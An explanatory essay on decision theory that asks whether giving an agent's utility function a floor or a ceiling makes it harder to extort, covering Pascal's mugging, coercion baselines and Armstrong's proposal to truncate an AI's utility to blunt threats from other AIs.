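# Utility floors and whether bounded agents are harder to threaten

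## What does it mean to threaten an agent whose utility is bounded?

A utility floor is a limit on how badly things can go for an agent, measured by the agent's own preferences. Decision theorists describe those preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The function has a floor at m if no outcome gets a number below m, and a ceiling at M if no outcome gets a number above M. An agent whose utility function has both is called a bounded agent.

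A threat works through what the target stands to lose, so a utility floor limits how much a threatener can take away. The most an agent can lose is the distance from its present utility down to the floor, m. This seems to protect the agent, but it is harder to say how much, or whether it discourages anyone from making threats. These questions have practical interest for people who study conflict between AI systems, since a developer may have some influence over an AI system's goals. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, counts extortion among the ways powerful AI systems could fail to cooperate. Carrying out a threat harms the target and usually the threatener too, so both can end up worse off than necessary. Clifton also worries about commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind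 itself to a demand before the other does.

Bounded utility is easy to confuse with bounded computing power. Clifton's "computationally bounded agents" have limited computing power, which limits how well they can work out what to do. Bounded utility limits how much can be at stake for an agent. An agent can have either limit without the other.

### Expected utility and its arbitrary scale

The numbers in a utility function come from choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holiday destinations. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility must be 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This is the lottery's expected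 utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. When objective probabilities aren't available, the agent uses its credences, which are the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, and these numbers would describe the traveller equally well. Each is four times the old number plus one. In general, if every utility is multiplied by a positive number a and increased by a constant b, the expected utility of every option becomes a times its old value plus b, because the probabilities add up to 1. The options keep their order, so no choice changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure with different zero points and units.

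A utility floor at minus one million is no deeper than a floor at zero, because a change of scale turns one into the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory notes that utility functions alone give no way to compare one person's utilities with another's, so we also can't use them to tell which of two agents has the lower floor. The size of the drop to the floor therefore doesn't, by itself, show how easy an agent is to threaten. A ratio of two utility differences within one agent is informative, such as the utility it would lose by conceding relative to the utility it could lose if the threat were carried out.

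A utility function with a floor still has one after any change of scale. A bounded agent's utilities can always be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agent's worst and best possible outcomes both exist, a present utility of, say, 0.7 then means that it is indifferent between its present situation and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst.

Unbounded utility is also different from infinite utility. In the standard theory every outcome gets an ordinary real number, so no single outcome is infinitely bad. For an agent without a floor, there is always an outcome that is worse by any given margin. Philosophers debated whether such agents make sense long before anyone connected the question with threats. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every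 toss. If the prizes are in units of utility, each possible length of the game adds the same amount to the expectation, so the total is infinite and the player should give up any finite prize for one round. A ceiling on utility removes the problem, because the prizes eventually stop growing. Vann McGee argued in 1999 that utility functions ought to be bounded, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rival theories of choice lists his proposal among the ways to avoid such paradoxes.

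### The threat as a game

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) modelled a threat in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept that response or punish the victim. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the website s-risks.org, adds an order of moves. The threatener first decides how much to demand, or makes no threat. The target then gives in or refuses. Finally, the threatener follows through or lets the matter drop.

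Suppose the target's present utility is u, giving in would lower that utility by c, and the threat is to reduce it to its floor m. The target cannot be sure what the threatener will do, so it needs a credence q1 that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target refuses, and a credence q0 that the threatener will carry it out even if the target complies. Kidnappers, for example, have killed hostages after taking the ransom.

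If the target refuses, its expected utility is

(1 − q1)u + q1m.

If it complies, its expected utility is

(1 − q0)(u − c) + q0m.

The cost c does not appear in the last term because a target at the floor has utility m whether or not it has paid. An agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well by complying when the second expression is no smaller than the first, and rearranging gives

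c ≤ (q1 − q0)(u − m)/(1 − q0).

If complying guarantees safety, q0 is zero and the condition becomes c ≤ q1(u − m). The target gives in if the concession reduces its utility by no more than the possible loss multiplied by the probability of suffering it. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change this, because it multiplies both sides by the same number.

In the longer formula, the right-hand side is zero when q1 equals q0, and the target should concede nothing because paying does not reduce the danger. The division by 1 − q0 means that, for a threatened loss of a given size, a floor can make an agent *more* willing to pay a threatener it distrusts. If a threatener will strike with probability 0.9 after a refusal and 0.5 after a payment, an agent whose losses simply added up, without a floor, would give up at most 0.4 of the threatened loss. An agent with a floor at the threatened outcome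 would give up as much as 0.8 of it, because half the time the threatener strikes anyway and leaves the agent at its floor, where having paid makes it no worse off.

The protection comes from the other factor, u − m, which no threat can enlarge. A milder threat, which would leave the target above m, puts less at stake. If compliance brings safety, a threat with credence q1 can therefore extract at most q1(u − m), regardless of the ceiling M. A sufficiently unlikely threat can't extract a large concession.

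The derivation also treats both credences as fixed facts about the threatener, which they may not be. If the threatener can foresee a refusal, it may never make the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives this as a reason for some agents to refuse even where the simple calculation favours giving in. But the threatener might just as well commit first and leave the target to adapt, and according to the essay, there is no obvious solution even when each side can predict the other perfectly.

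### Alice and Bob

In another example from the same essay, Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and each one's utility equals the amount of money they have. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob not to press it. This can end in four ways.

| Bob | Alice | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
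| Refuses | Presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Pays | Does not press | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Pays | Presses | $10,500 | $0 |

Treat zero dollars as Bob's floor. Then u is 10,000, m is 0 and c is 1,000. If Bob is sure that paying will keep him safe, he should pay when 1,000 is at most q1 × 10,000, that is, when he thinks there is at least a one in ten chance that Alice would press the button after a refusal. If he thinks there is also a 5% chance that she will press it after taking his money, the break-even credence rises to 14.5%. (Paying then has an expected value of 0.95 × $9,000, or $8,550, and so does refusing.)

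It is unclear whether Bob's credence should be anywhere near that. Once he has refused, Alice has $10,000 if she does nothing and $9,500 if she presses, so in a single encounter with no outside consequences she has no reason to press. Ellsberg saw threats as inherently implausible because carrying them out is usually against the threatener's interests, even irrational, so the threatener has to find a way to make them plausible. Alice might do this by committing in advance to press, or she might want a reputation for ruthlessness with the next victim.

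Reputation affects Bob too. If paying invites later threats, c has to include their cost. If they would cost him another $2,000, conceding would cost $3,000 in total, and he should hold out unless he thought the danger was at least 30%.

Bob's floor in this example exists only because he has a limited amount of money, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* removes it in a variation where Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to retaliate, the essay treats the situation as equivalent to one in which Alice's button costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Bob owns only $10,000, so a footnote adds the assumption that his money can be negative. Since his utility still equals his money, each further dollar of debt lowers it by the same amount, without limit. If his utility instead stopped falling at zero dollars, he would lose at most 10,000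 units of it, however deep in debt he went. Retaliating would then not lower his utility, because the $1,000 loss would fall below the floor. A floor in the utility function holds whatever the threatener can do, even if that includes putting Bob in debt.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

Alice's proposal, like an ordinary sale, has the form "pay me, and I will do what you prefer." The comparison with how Bob would have fared otherwise makes it a threat. The philosopher Robert Nozick set out the modern form of this idea in his 1969 essay "Coercion". Kiener's *Coercion*, an encyclopedia article on the debate that followed, describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. The baseline is the outcome against which one measures "worse" and "better".

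The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the proposed outcome that the recipient likes less with the baseline. A passer-by who refuses to give an armed robber her valuables gets hurt, and people normally keep their valuables without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who declines to pay a salesman gets no holiday, which is how things stood before, so the salesman is making an offer. The wording of a proposal isn't enough to tell which it is, since "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company.

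Hillel Steiner proposed an ordering in 1975 that makes the comparison exact. Let n be how good things would have been for the target had nobody made the proposal, a how good they are if it complies, and b how good they are if it refuses. A threat has n > a > b. For a target threatened with its floor, and ignoring any doubt about what the threatener will do, that means u > u − c > m. *Coercive Offers* objects to Steiner's ordering because an offer is still an offer even if the recipient would rather refuse it. The same goes for threats. If Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and backs the demand with a 2% chance of ruin, Bob should refuse, but she has still threatened him.

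The right baseline can be hard to choose. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which for the slave is the moral one. Critics replied that preferences are a poor guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a customer who would like free electricity. If preferences always settled the baseline, proposing to cut off his power unless he pays would count as a coercive threat.

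*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a non-moral definition, on which the default is whatever the proposer would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. Pressing the button costs Alice $500, so her default is to leave it alone, and her demand is extortion. But if pressing it *earned* her $500, destroying Bob's savings would be the default and charging him $1,000 to refrain would count as trade, though few people in Bob's position would call it that.

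None of this affects the calculation in the previous section, because the target compares refusing with complying and does not use the baseline. An agent that only maximises expected utility therefore responds in the same way to a threat and an offer with the same stakes. The baseline matters for an agent that wants to refuse threats as a matter of policy while still accepting good offers, since it has to tell them apart. A utility floor does not depend on this distinction, because it limits how much any outcome can lower the agent's utility, regardless of who caused the outcome or what the proposal is called.

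### Four kinds of agent

A threat can lower the target's utility by at most u − m, the distance from its present utility u down to its floor m, and an offer can raise it by at most M − u, the distance up to its ceiling M. An agent can have only a floor, only a ceiling, both, or neither.

| Agent | Is the largest possible loss finite? | Is the largest possible gain finite? |
|---|---|---|
| No bounds | No | No |
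| Floor only | Yes | No |
| Ceiling only | No | Yes |
| Floor and ceiling | Yes | Yes |

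## Does a floor stop large but unlikely threats?

An agent whose utility has no floor can always lose more, so a threatener with little credibility can compensate by threatening something worse. Suppose the target believes that giving in would keep it safe, and that if it refuses, there is a one in a million chance that the threatener will follow through. It should give in whenever the threatened loss is more than a million times as large as the concession. If the chance is one in a trillion, the loss has to be more than a trillion times as large, but for any chance above zero, some threat is large enough.

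### Pascal's mugging

The best-known version of this problem comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars. He says that our world is a computer simulation and that, if he isn't paid, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, about 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

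The target can justify keeping the five dollars only if their credence in the threat is about as small as the number of victims is large. Assuming that the stranger is lying, as most people would, is not enough. Yudkowsky considered an agent that sets its initial credences by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. If a hypothesis takes n bits to write down as a computer program, its initial credence is roughly 2 to the power of −n. This penalizes complicated stories severely, but some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so the threatened harm can grow much faster than the credence shrinks. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later worked through a smaller case. A story that takes 332 bits to specify gets a credence of about 10^−100, which is enough to offset a claim about a googol lives (10^100). To offset a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the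 story would need more than a googol bits, even though a googolplex can be defined in a few words.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger promises Pascal extra happy days of life in return for his wallet. Pascal's utility counts happy days without limit, and he values the wallet's contents at one such day. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and would keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days and his loss is one, so he hands over the wallet. The arithmetic is the same for a threat of 1,000 quadrillion days of misery, if each is as bad as a happy day is good.

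A floor protects against the threat, but protecting against the offer takes a ceiling, so an agent with only a floor could still lose its wallet to Bostrom's mugger. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) contrasts the two versions using a different defense, a commitment to ignore all blackmail, which deals with the threat but not the offer.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post doubted that paying would help. One asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less. For all anyone knows, typing "QWERTYUIOP" might set off a catastrophe outside the simulation, but that is no reason to avoid typing it. In this report's notation, the reader was suggesting that q1 equals q0, so conceding would not change the probability of the deaths. Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If so, an agent without a floor has reason to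 concede when the threatened loss is large enough, however small the gap between q1 and q0.

### Arguments for and against bounds

A bounded utility function removes the problem in principle, and some arguments for bounding utility don't involve a mugger. The agent in Yudkowsky's post has to consider every hypothesis on which its actions affect vast numbers of people, whether or not anyone mentions it. He later explained that the possible utilities grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so the sum that should give an action's expected utility doesn't converge. *Comments on Pascal's Mugging*, a forum post, quotes a theorem that computable utility functions give convergent expected utilities only if they are bounded.

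Another argument comes from the axioms behind expected utility theory. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that the standard axioms imply bounded utility. The important one here is continuity. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X combined with a small enough risk of Z should still be better than Y. For an agent without a floor, let Z be a St. Petersburg game in which the player loses utility instead of winning it. The expected loss is infinite, so no risk of Z is small enough and the axiom fails. (This only works if the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. If every gamble has finitely many, they allow unbounded utility.)

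Vann McGee's argument for bounded utility, which *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025) summarises, relies on an infinite series of bets. An agent with unbounded utility finds each bet favourable but is certain to lose if it takes them all. McGee admitted that nobody ever gets to make infinitely many bets, but he thought a good standard of rationality should still hold if someone did. A commenter on the 2025 post objected that the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − ... can come out as plus or minus infinity depending on how one groups the terms, yet mathematicians don't conclude that there must be a largest integer.

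The main objections to bounds concern the values they imply. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call an agent "negatively reckless" if it would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more. An agent that maximises expected utility can avoid this only by having a floor, but the floor makes it "negatively timid". Close to the floor, it will turn down a deal that greatly reduces the amount of suffering if the deal also makes suffering slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find both attitudes implausible. They are especially sceptical that value has a lower bound, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad.

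Kosonen gives an example that applies directly to floors. In the first of two gambles, a large number of unhappy people will exist if a coin lands heads, and someone gets a lollipop if it lands tails. In the second, heads means far more unhappy people and tails means two lollipops. Suppose the smaller number of unhappy lives already brings utility to within 0.0001 of the floor. Adding more such lives can lower utility by at most another 0.0001. If the extra lollipop is worth 0.0002, the agent should choose the second gamble.

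Bounds also make an agent's choices depend on things it cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that with a ceiling on value, ending extreme poverty on Earth might hardly matter if enough good things happened in distant galaxies long ago. Similarly, if value has a floor and enough disasters have already happened, preventing suffering might hardly matter.

These objections are hard to separate from the benefit, because the floor stops the mugger by making the agent insensitive to scale. An agent whose utility reaches its floor at a billion deaths has no reason to respond when the mugger raises the number to 3↑↑↑↑3, but it would also have no reason to prevent the extra deaths if they were real.

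### The credence cut-off

If paying brings safety, a target with a floor complies only when c ≤ q1(u − m). Dividing both sides by u − m shows that the threat fails whenever

q1 < c/(u − m).

This expression does not include the size of the threatened harm. Suppose a target has a present utility of 0.6 and a floor of 0, and the threatener demands something worth 0.03. The cut-off is 0.03/0.6, or 5%. If the target's credence is 4%, the threatener has to ask for less or become more believable. Describing a worse harm won't help, because the target already treats the threatened outcome as the worst there is.

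If the target thinks there is a chance q0 that the threatener will cause the disaster even after being paid, the cut-off rises to q0 + (1 − q0)c/(u − m). When q0 is 2%, the same target refuses unless it thinks the chance of disaster after refusing is at least 6.9%. So people's slight tendency to keep their word isn't enough to make this target pay.

The cut-off is lower for a smaller demand, and losing five dollars is very small compared with the worst thing that could happen. A commenter on *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* objected that the mugging still works if the bounds are wide enough, and Kosonen agrees. Suppose the floor comes from truncation, so that deaths count equally until the total reaches the floor and count for nothing after that. Suppose also that each death is a million times as bad as losing five dollars. At Pascal's credence of one in 10 quadrillion,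 this agent refuses only if falling from its present utility to the floor is less than 10 quadrillion times as bad as losing five dollars. That limit is equivalent to ten billion deaths, which is not many more than the number of people alive today.

A designer could lower the floor so that the agent cares about larger disasters, but each tenfold increase in depth divides the cut-off by ten. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* wrote that a bound within the range of practical decisions looks like indifference to scale, while one far outside that range has no practical effect.

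The second half of this is too pessimistic. With a floor at 10^30 deaths, the agent pays five dollars only if its credence in the threat is above 10^−36. Solomonoff induction assigns a lower initial credence than that to any story that takes more than about 120 bits to specify, and a full account of the mugger's powers and the world he comes from would probably take more. Without a floor, the mugger could make up for the low credence by threatening more deaths, but with even a very deep floor he needs evidence.

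### Credible threats and repeated demands

A floor gives little protection against a threat that the target takes seriously. If the target with a utility of 0.6 thinks there is a 50% chance that the threatener will follow through, it should give up as much as 0.3 to avoid being reduced to its floor. If it is certain that the threatener will follow through, it should give up almost everything.

A threatener with little credibility can also extract more by splitting a large demand into small ones. At a credence of 5%, a single demand can extract at most 0.03 from this target. But suppose the threatener demands 0.01 repeatedly, with an equally credible threat each time. A target that considers each demand by itself pays as long as 0.01 is less than 5% of its remaining distance from the floor. It makes forty payments and stops when it is 0.2 above the floor. To extract the same 0.4 in a single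 demand, the threatener would need a credence of 67%.

| Cost of each demand | Credence needed for the first payment | Utility left when the target stops paying, at a credence of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.17% | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 1.7% | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 3.3% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 16.7% | 0.6 (it never pays) |

The target eventually stops giving in because each concession leaves it with less to lose. In general, it stops when it is c/q1 above the floor, so a patient threatener can take nearly everything by making very small demands. This may work even if the threat is a bluff, because a target that always gives in never finds out what would have happened if it had refused, and its credence could stay at 5% throughout.

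Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar series of trades. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers him ten years instead, with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999 times that, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of living through the night. If his utility had a ceiling, he would stop trading once more years added too little to justify the risk. The floor in the extortion case works the same way, but it may stop the target only when there is little left to save.

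A target that foresees the whole series of demands has a good reason to refuse the first. If that were the only demand, the target would do better to pay, since paying leaves it with 0.59 and refusing has an expected utility of 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. But making all forty payments leaves it with 0.2, and paying once before refusing gives it an expected utility of about 0.56 (0.95 × 0.59). If the threatener would either strike or give up for good after a refusal, the target does best to refuse immediately.

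This depends on a refusal ending the series. Suppose the target meets forty unrelated threateners, each of whom will make a demand regardless of how it answered the others. If it refuses them all, it has only a 13% chance of escaping every threat, and its expected utility is 0.08. Paying them all is better, since it leaves a utility of 0.2. So foresight helps mainly when later demands depend on the target's earlier answers, as they often will. One reader of Yudkowsky's post worried that once word got around that he paid muggers, he would have no acceptable outcomes left. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. The two discuss how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings.

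### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An agent could also keep its utilities unbounded and ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. It would then dismiss Pascal's mugger without assuming that additional suffering stops mattering at some point.

Unlike the cut-off that a floor creates, the threshold doesn't depend on how much the threatener demands. If an agent without a floor ignores probabilities below one in a million but gives a threat a credence of two in a million, the threatener can extract any concession by naming a large enough loss. The target with a utility of 0.6 and a floor of 0 would give up no more than 0.0000012 to the same threatener. A threshold this low also doesn't stop a series of small demands at a credence of 5%.

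It is difficult to say which outcomes an agent should ignore. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a 1/2 chance of ten years of happy life. Those years could go in many slightly different ways, each of which might have a probability below the threshold. An agent that counted them separately would ignore the whole prospect. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, tail discounting, in which the agent uses the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes only to break ties. They think this still leads to implausibly extreme timidity. Kosonen adds that agents who discount small probabilities may be vulnerable to money pumps, series of choices that lead to a sure loss. Discounting meant to prevent exploitation might therefore expose the agent to a different kind.

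The choice of threshold can also seem arbitrary. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) looks for a principled reason to ignore some probabilities but concedes that a little arbitrariness remains. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, a short proposal for AI agents, Razdan suggests using the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed catastrophically, which might be 10^−10 or less. If a hypothesis is less likely than that, apparent evidence for it is more likely to come from a malfunction than from the hypothesis being true. Razdan discusses promises rather than threats and has not tested the idea. Razdan doesn't think rationality requires bounded utility, since an AI might reasonably value every additional paperclip as much as the last, but recommends it as an extra layer of protection.

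### Lowering credence as the stakes rise

Ordinary people become more suspicious as a promise becomes more extravagant, and at first Bostrom's Pascal does too. He thinks the chance of getting 100 livres back from the mugger is perhaps one in a thousand, and the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower. Baumann (2009), replying to Bostrom in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. Pascal gets into trouble when he abandons it and assigns the same probability to every promise the mugger might make, however generous.

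Even without a floor, the mugger gains nothing by raising the stakes if the target's credence in the threat falls at least as fast as the threatened loss grows. For example, if the target gives a credence of k/L to a threatened loss of L, its expected loss from refusing is k for every L, so it refuses whenever k is less than the concession.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested why credences should fall in this way. Only a few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of X others, so anyone should start with a credence of about one in X that they are one of them. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty, and *Pascal's Muggle* explores how it might go wrong. The mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. When the target refuses, he tears open the sky and shows the machine he will use. The target still refuses, because it would need about a googol bits of evidence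 to overcome its initial credence, and no human experience contains that much. The same target would have to reject a well-supported theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

The problem is less serious at realistic scales. Yudkowsky estimated that the penalty for believing that humans could affect all the life the reachable universe might support is about 10^−68, which takes only about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Despite his misgivings, he found no better way to set initial credences than to combine a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. An agent with a floor doesn't need to resist evidence so strongly. It can refuse the mugger in an ordinary alley, but raise its credence to 90% and pay the five dollars if it sees the sky open.

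A leverage penalty, which penalizes extravagant claims, may not work against a mugger whose claims are less outlandish. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger wants Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic, though minuscule, chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on magic powers. A floor or a ceiling limits how much the distant future can count for, however plausible the story, but whether that limit lets Pascal refuse depends, again, on how wide the bounds are.

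## Does a floor help an agent that has no ceiling?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed giving an AI's utility a floor but no ceiling. In his forum post *Change utility, reduce extortion*, he presents this as a crude hack that would limit the damage from extortion, since nobody has a full solution.

### Cutting off the utility function

Armstrong imagines a friendly AI, meaning one whose goals are good for us, that maximises an unbounded utility function U. Another AI could threaten it with unlimited disutility, which gives the threatener a lot of leverage. If the threatener carried out the threat, the outcome could be very bad.

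The designers first look for a level z that U would never fall below "naturally and realistically". By "naturally", Armstrong means that incompetence or indifference would not be enough to push U below z, so some AI would have to lower it deliberately. By "realistically", he means that the designers are confident that both a chance fall below z and the existence of an AI whose actual goal is to minimise U are extremely unlikely. They then replace U with a truncated function U′, which equals U when U is above z and equals z when U is below it, so z is the AI's floor.

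Suppose U is now 0, the worst plausible accident would lower it to −1,000, and a malicious AI could lower it to −1,000,000. The threatener demands something that would lower U by 20. Without a floor, and assuming that complying ends the threat, the friendly AI should give in if it thinks the threatener is at least 0.002% likely to follow through. With the floor z at −1,000, the cut-off is 2%, a thousand times higher. Setting z at −100 would raise the cut-off to 20%, but the AI would then see no difference between a moderate accident and the worst one.

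The floor could also limit the harm when a threat fails and the threatener carries it out. The designers still care about U, even though the AI cares about U′. Threatening to push U below z gives a threatener no extra leverage over the AI, so Armstrong expects it not to make such threats. The floor limits harm best if pushing U lower takes the threatener extra effort or resources. If the easiest way to push U down to −1,000 also pushes it to −5,000, the floor gives the threatener no reason to avoid the extra harm.

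Armstrong argues that the floor should hardly affect the AI's ordinary performance, because U almost never falls below z by accident. If U does fall below z, the AI still wants to raise it back above z, but it doesn't care how far below z U is, which could make it reckless. Suppose U has fallen to −1,010, and the AI can either raise it to −1,001 for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance of −999 and a 99% chance of −1,000,000. The AI gambles, because the certain improvement doesn't reach the floor and so is worth nothing to it.

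### Making z the worst point

Armstrong acknowledges that designers may dislike this flat region and suggests a second function, U″, which restores the correct order of the outcomes below z. The threatener would still have no reason to push U below z and would aim for z itself.

For that to be true, z has to be the lowest point of U″, so every outcome that U ranks below z must have a higher utility than z under U″. For example, U″ could equal U down to z and assign everything below z a utility between z + 1 and z + 2, with the worst outcomes nearest z + 1. A threatener that causes an outcome worse than z would then leave the AI better off than at z by the AI's own standards, which weakens the threat.

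Armstrong grants that the function is weird around z, but says the AI would not want to be there and would almost certainly not get there by accident. But a threatener could take it there on purpose. If U were slightly above z, the AI in this example would want to push it just below z, where its utility is almost z + 2. It would then have no reason to bring U back above z unless it could raise it to about z + 2 or higher. A smaller jump at z would reduce this problem, but would also give the threatener less reason to stop at z.

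Designers could instead let utility flatten gradually below z, approaching a floor at z − 1 without reaching it. The AI would always prefer the less terrible of two outcomes, but the threatener could gain a little leverage by threatening something worse.

| Utility below z | Does the AI still prefer higher U there? | Does the threatener gain leverage by going below z? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Yes | Yes, without limit |
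| Truncated | No | No |
| Armstrong's second function | Yes | No, it loses some |
| Flattens gradually | Yes | Yes, but only a little |

Armstrong has also suggested a more extreme way to change what the AI counts as worst. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann quotes Armstrong's function, which gives one excellent outcome a utility of 1, another excellent outcome −1, and everything else 0. An AI that maximised this function and an enemy that minimised it would both bring about something excellent, under certain assumptions about which combinations of outcomes are possible. But the AI would be indifferent between all other outcomes. Baumann himself proposes adding an unimportant goal for threateners to target, and leaves the comparison with Armstrong's cut-off to future research.

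### Threats to withhold gains

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a threatener doesn't need to threaten unlimited losses if the AI can hope for unlimited gains. The threatener could instead threaten to stop U from ever rising above some level. If the threatener's demands don't conflict with the AI's goals, the AI has little reason to refuse.

Suppose an AI has a floor at 0 and a utility of 10 today, and expects to reach 1,000 if nobody interferes. It would lose 990 if someone carried out a threat to keep it at 10 forever, and only 10 more if they reduced it to its floor forever. If it expected to reach a million, it would lose 999,990 by staying at 10. The floor protects this AI very little, because most of what it could lose is future gains.

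In the earlier formula, u should include everything the AI can expect if it is left alone. The most it can lose is still u − m, but without a ceiling, nothing limits u.

Whether this counts as extortion depends on the baseline. Blocking gains that the AI could have made by itself is extortion, but refusing to give it a gift isn't. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong notes that people negotiating a trade constantly threaten to walk away, which isn't extortion by itself.

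Expectations can make it hard to tell a punishment from a withheld reward. The economist Frances Z. Xu Lee, who models how a principal rewards and punishes an agent, points out that workers who expect good conditions will treat the absence of free smoothies as a punishment, while those who expect bad conditions won't object to sharing an office. An AI that comes to rely on another's help could likewise treat losing it as a harm.

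In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong contrasts extortion ("give me something or I'll hurt you") with brinksmanship ("offer me something or I'll blow up our deal"). He considers extortion much more powerful because the default is different. An agent that loses one deal may find another partner, but trading with somebody else doesn't protect it from someone determined to harm it. The commenter's threat is extortion if the threatener can block gains from every source.

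The commenter suggested adding an upper bound to either of Armstrong's functions. Armstrong replied that "we would like an infinite carrot", and that cutting off U at the top would almost guarantee that we never get more than the ceiling allows. An AI with a ceiling has no reason to improve a future that already reaches it.

A floor can have little effect on an AI's useful decisions because the AI rarely needs to choose between outcomes below z. A ceiling is harder to place because the AI is meant to produce very good outcomes. If the designers put it above anything the AI could realistically achieve, they lose almost nothing, and the ceiling still stops a mugger who promises fantastic rewards. But a ceiling that high doesn't reduce the realistic gains that a threatener could block.

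A gradual ceiling would preserve the AI's preference for better outcomes but make it less willing to take risks for them. Suppose the AI assigns a utility of V/(V + 1) to a future of value V. A future of value 99 then has a utility of 0.99, and one of value 99,000 has a utility of about 0.99999. The AI prefers the second, but wouldn't give up the first for a 99% chance of the second and a 1% chance of nothing.

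### Letting the target grow first

The same commenter described a way around the floor that doesn't depend on future gains. The threatener waits until the AI has reached a very high utility, then threatens to take it all away. The possible loss, u − m, grows with u, so waiting can make it as large as the threatener likes. If the floor is 0 and the threatener demands something that costs 20, an AI with a utility of 100 gives in when its credence in the threat is at least 20%. With a utility of 10,000, it gives in when its credence is at least 0.2%.

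The commenter thought an AI might respond by staying below the level at which it expected the threat, and compared this to loss aversion, the human tendency to care more about losing something than about gaining it. Someone replied that the AI shouldn't change its values to do this, and could instead wait below that level until it was sure the threatener couldn't do any damage.

Even an AI that isn't loss-averse can have reason to delay growing, but delaying is often a mistake. Suppose a threatener will appear as soon as the AI reaches a utility of b. The AI can always refuse, so if it grows, it expects at least (1 − q1)b + q1m. It should stay at a lower level a only if a is greater than that. With b at 1,000, the floor m at 0 and the credence q1 at 30%, an AI at 800 should stay where it is, but an AI at 600 should grow. If the credence is only 1%, staying put makes sense only above 990.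 A threatener can gain more from a richer target, but that target usually ends up better off than a poor one even after it gives in.

The commenter also noted that an AI with a high utility may be better able to resist threats. It could choose to grow in ways that help it resist. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a potential target could accumulate resources that are useless to threateners, such as knowledge, instead of more flexible ones such as money.

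### When an agent has both bounds

A ceiling limits what a threatener can gain by waiting. The agent's utility u can never rise above the ceiling M, so the agent can never have more than M − m to lose, where m is the floor. Its largest possible loss, u − m, and its largest possible gain, M − u, always add up to M − m. As the agent's situation improves, threats against it therefore become stronger and offers become weaker.

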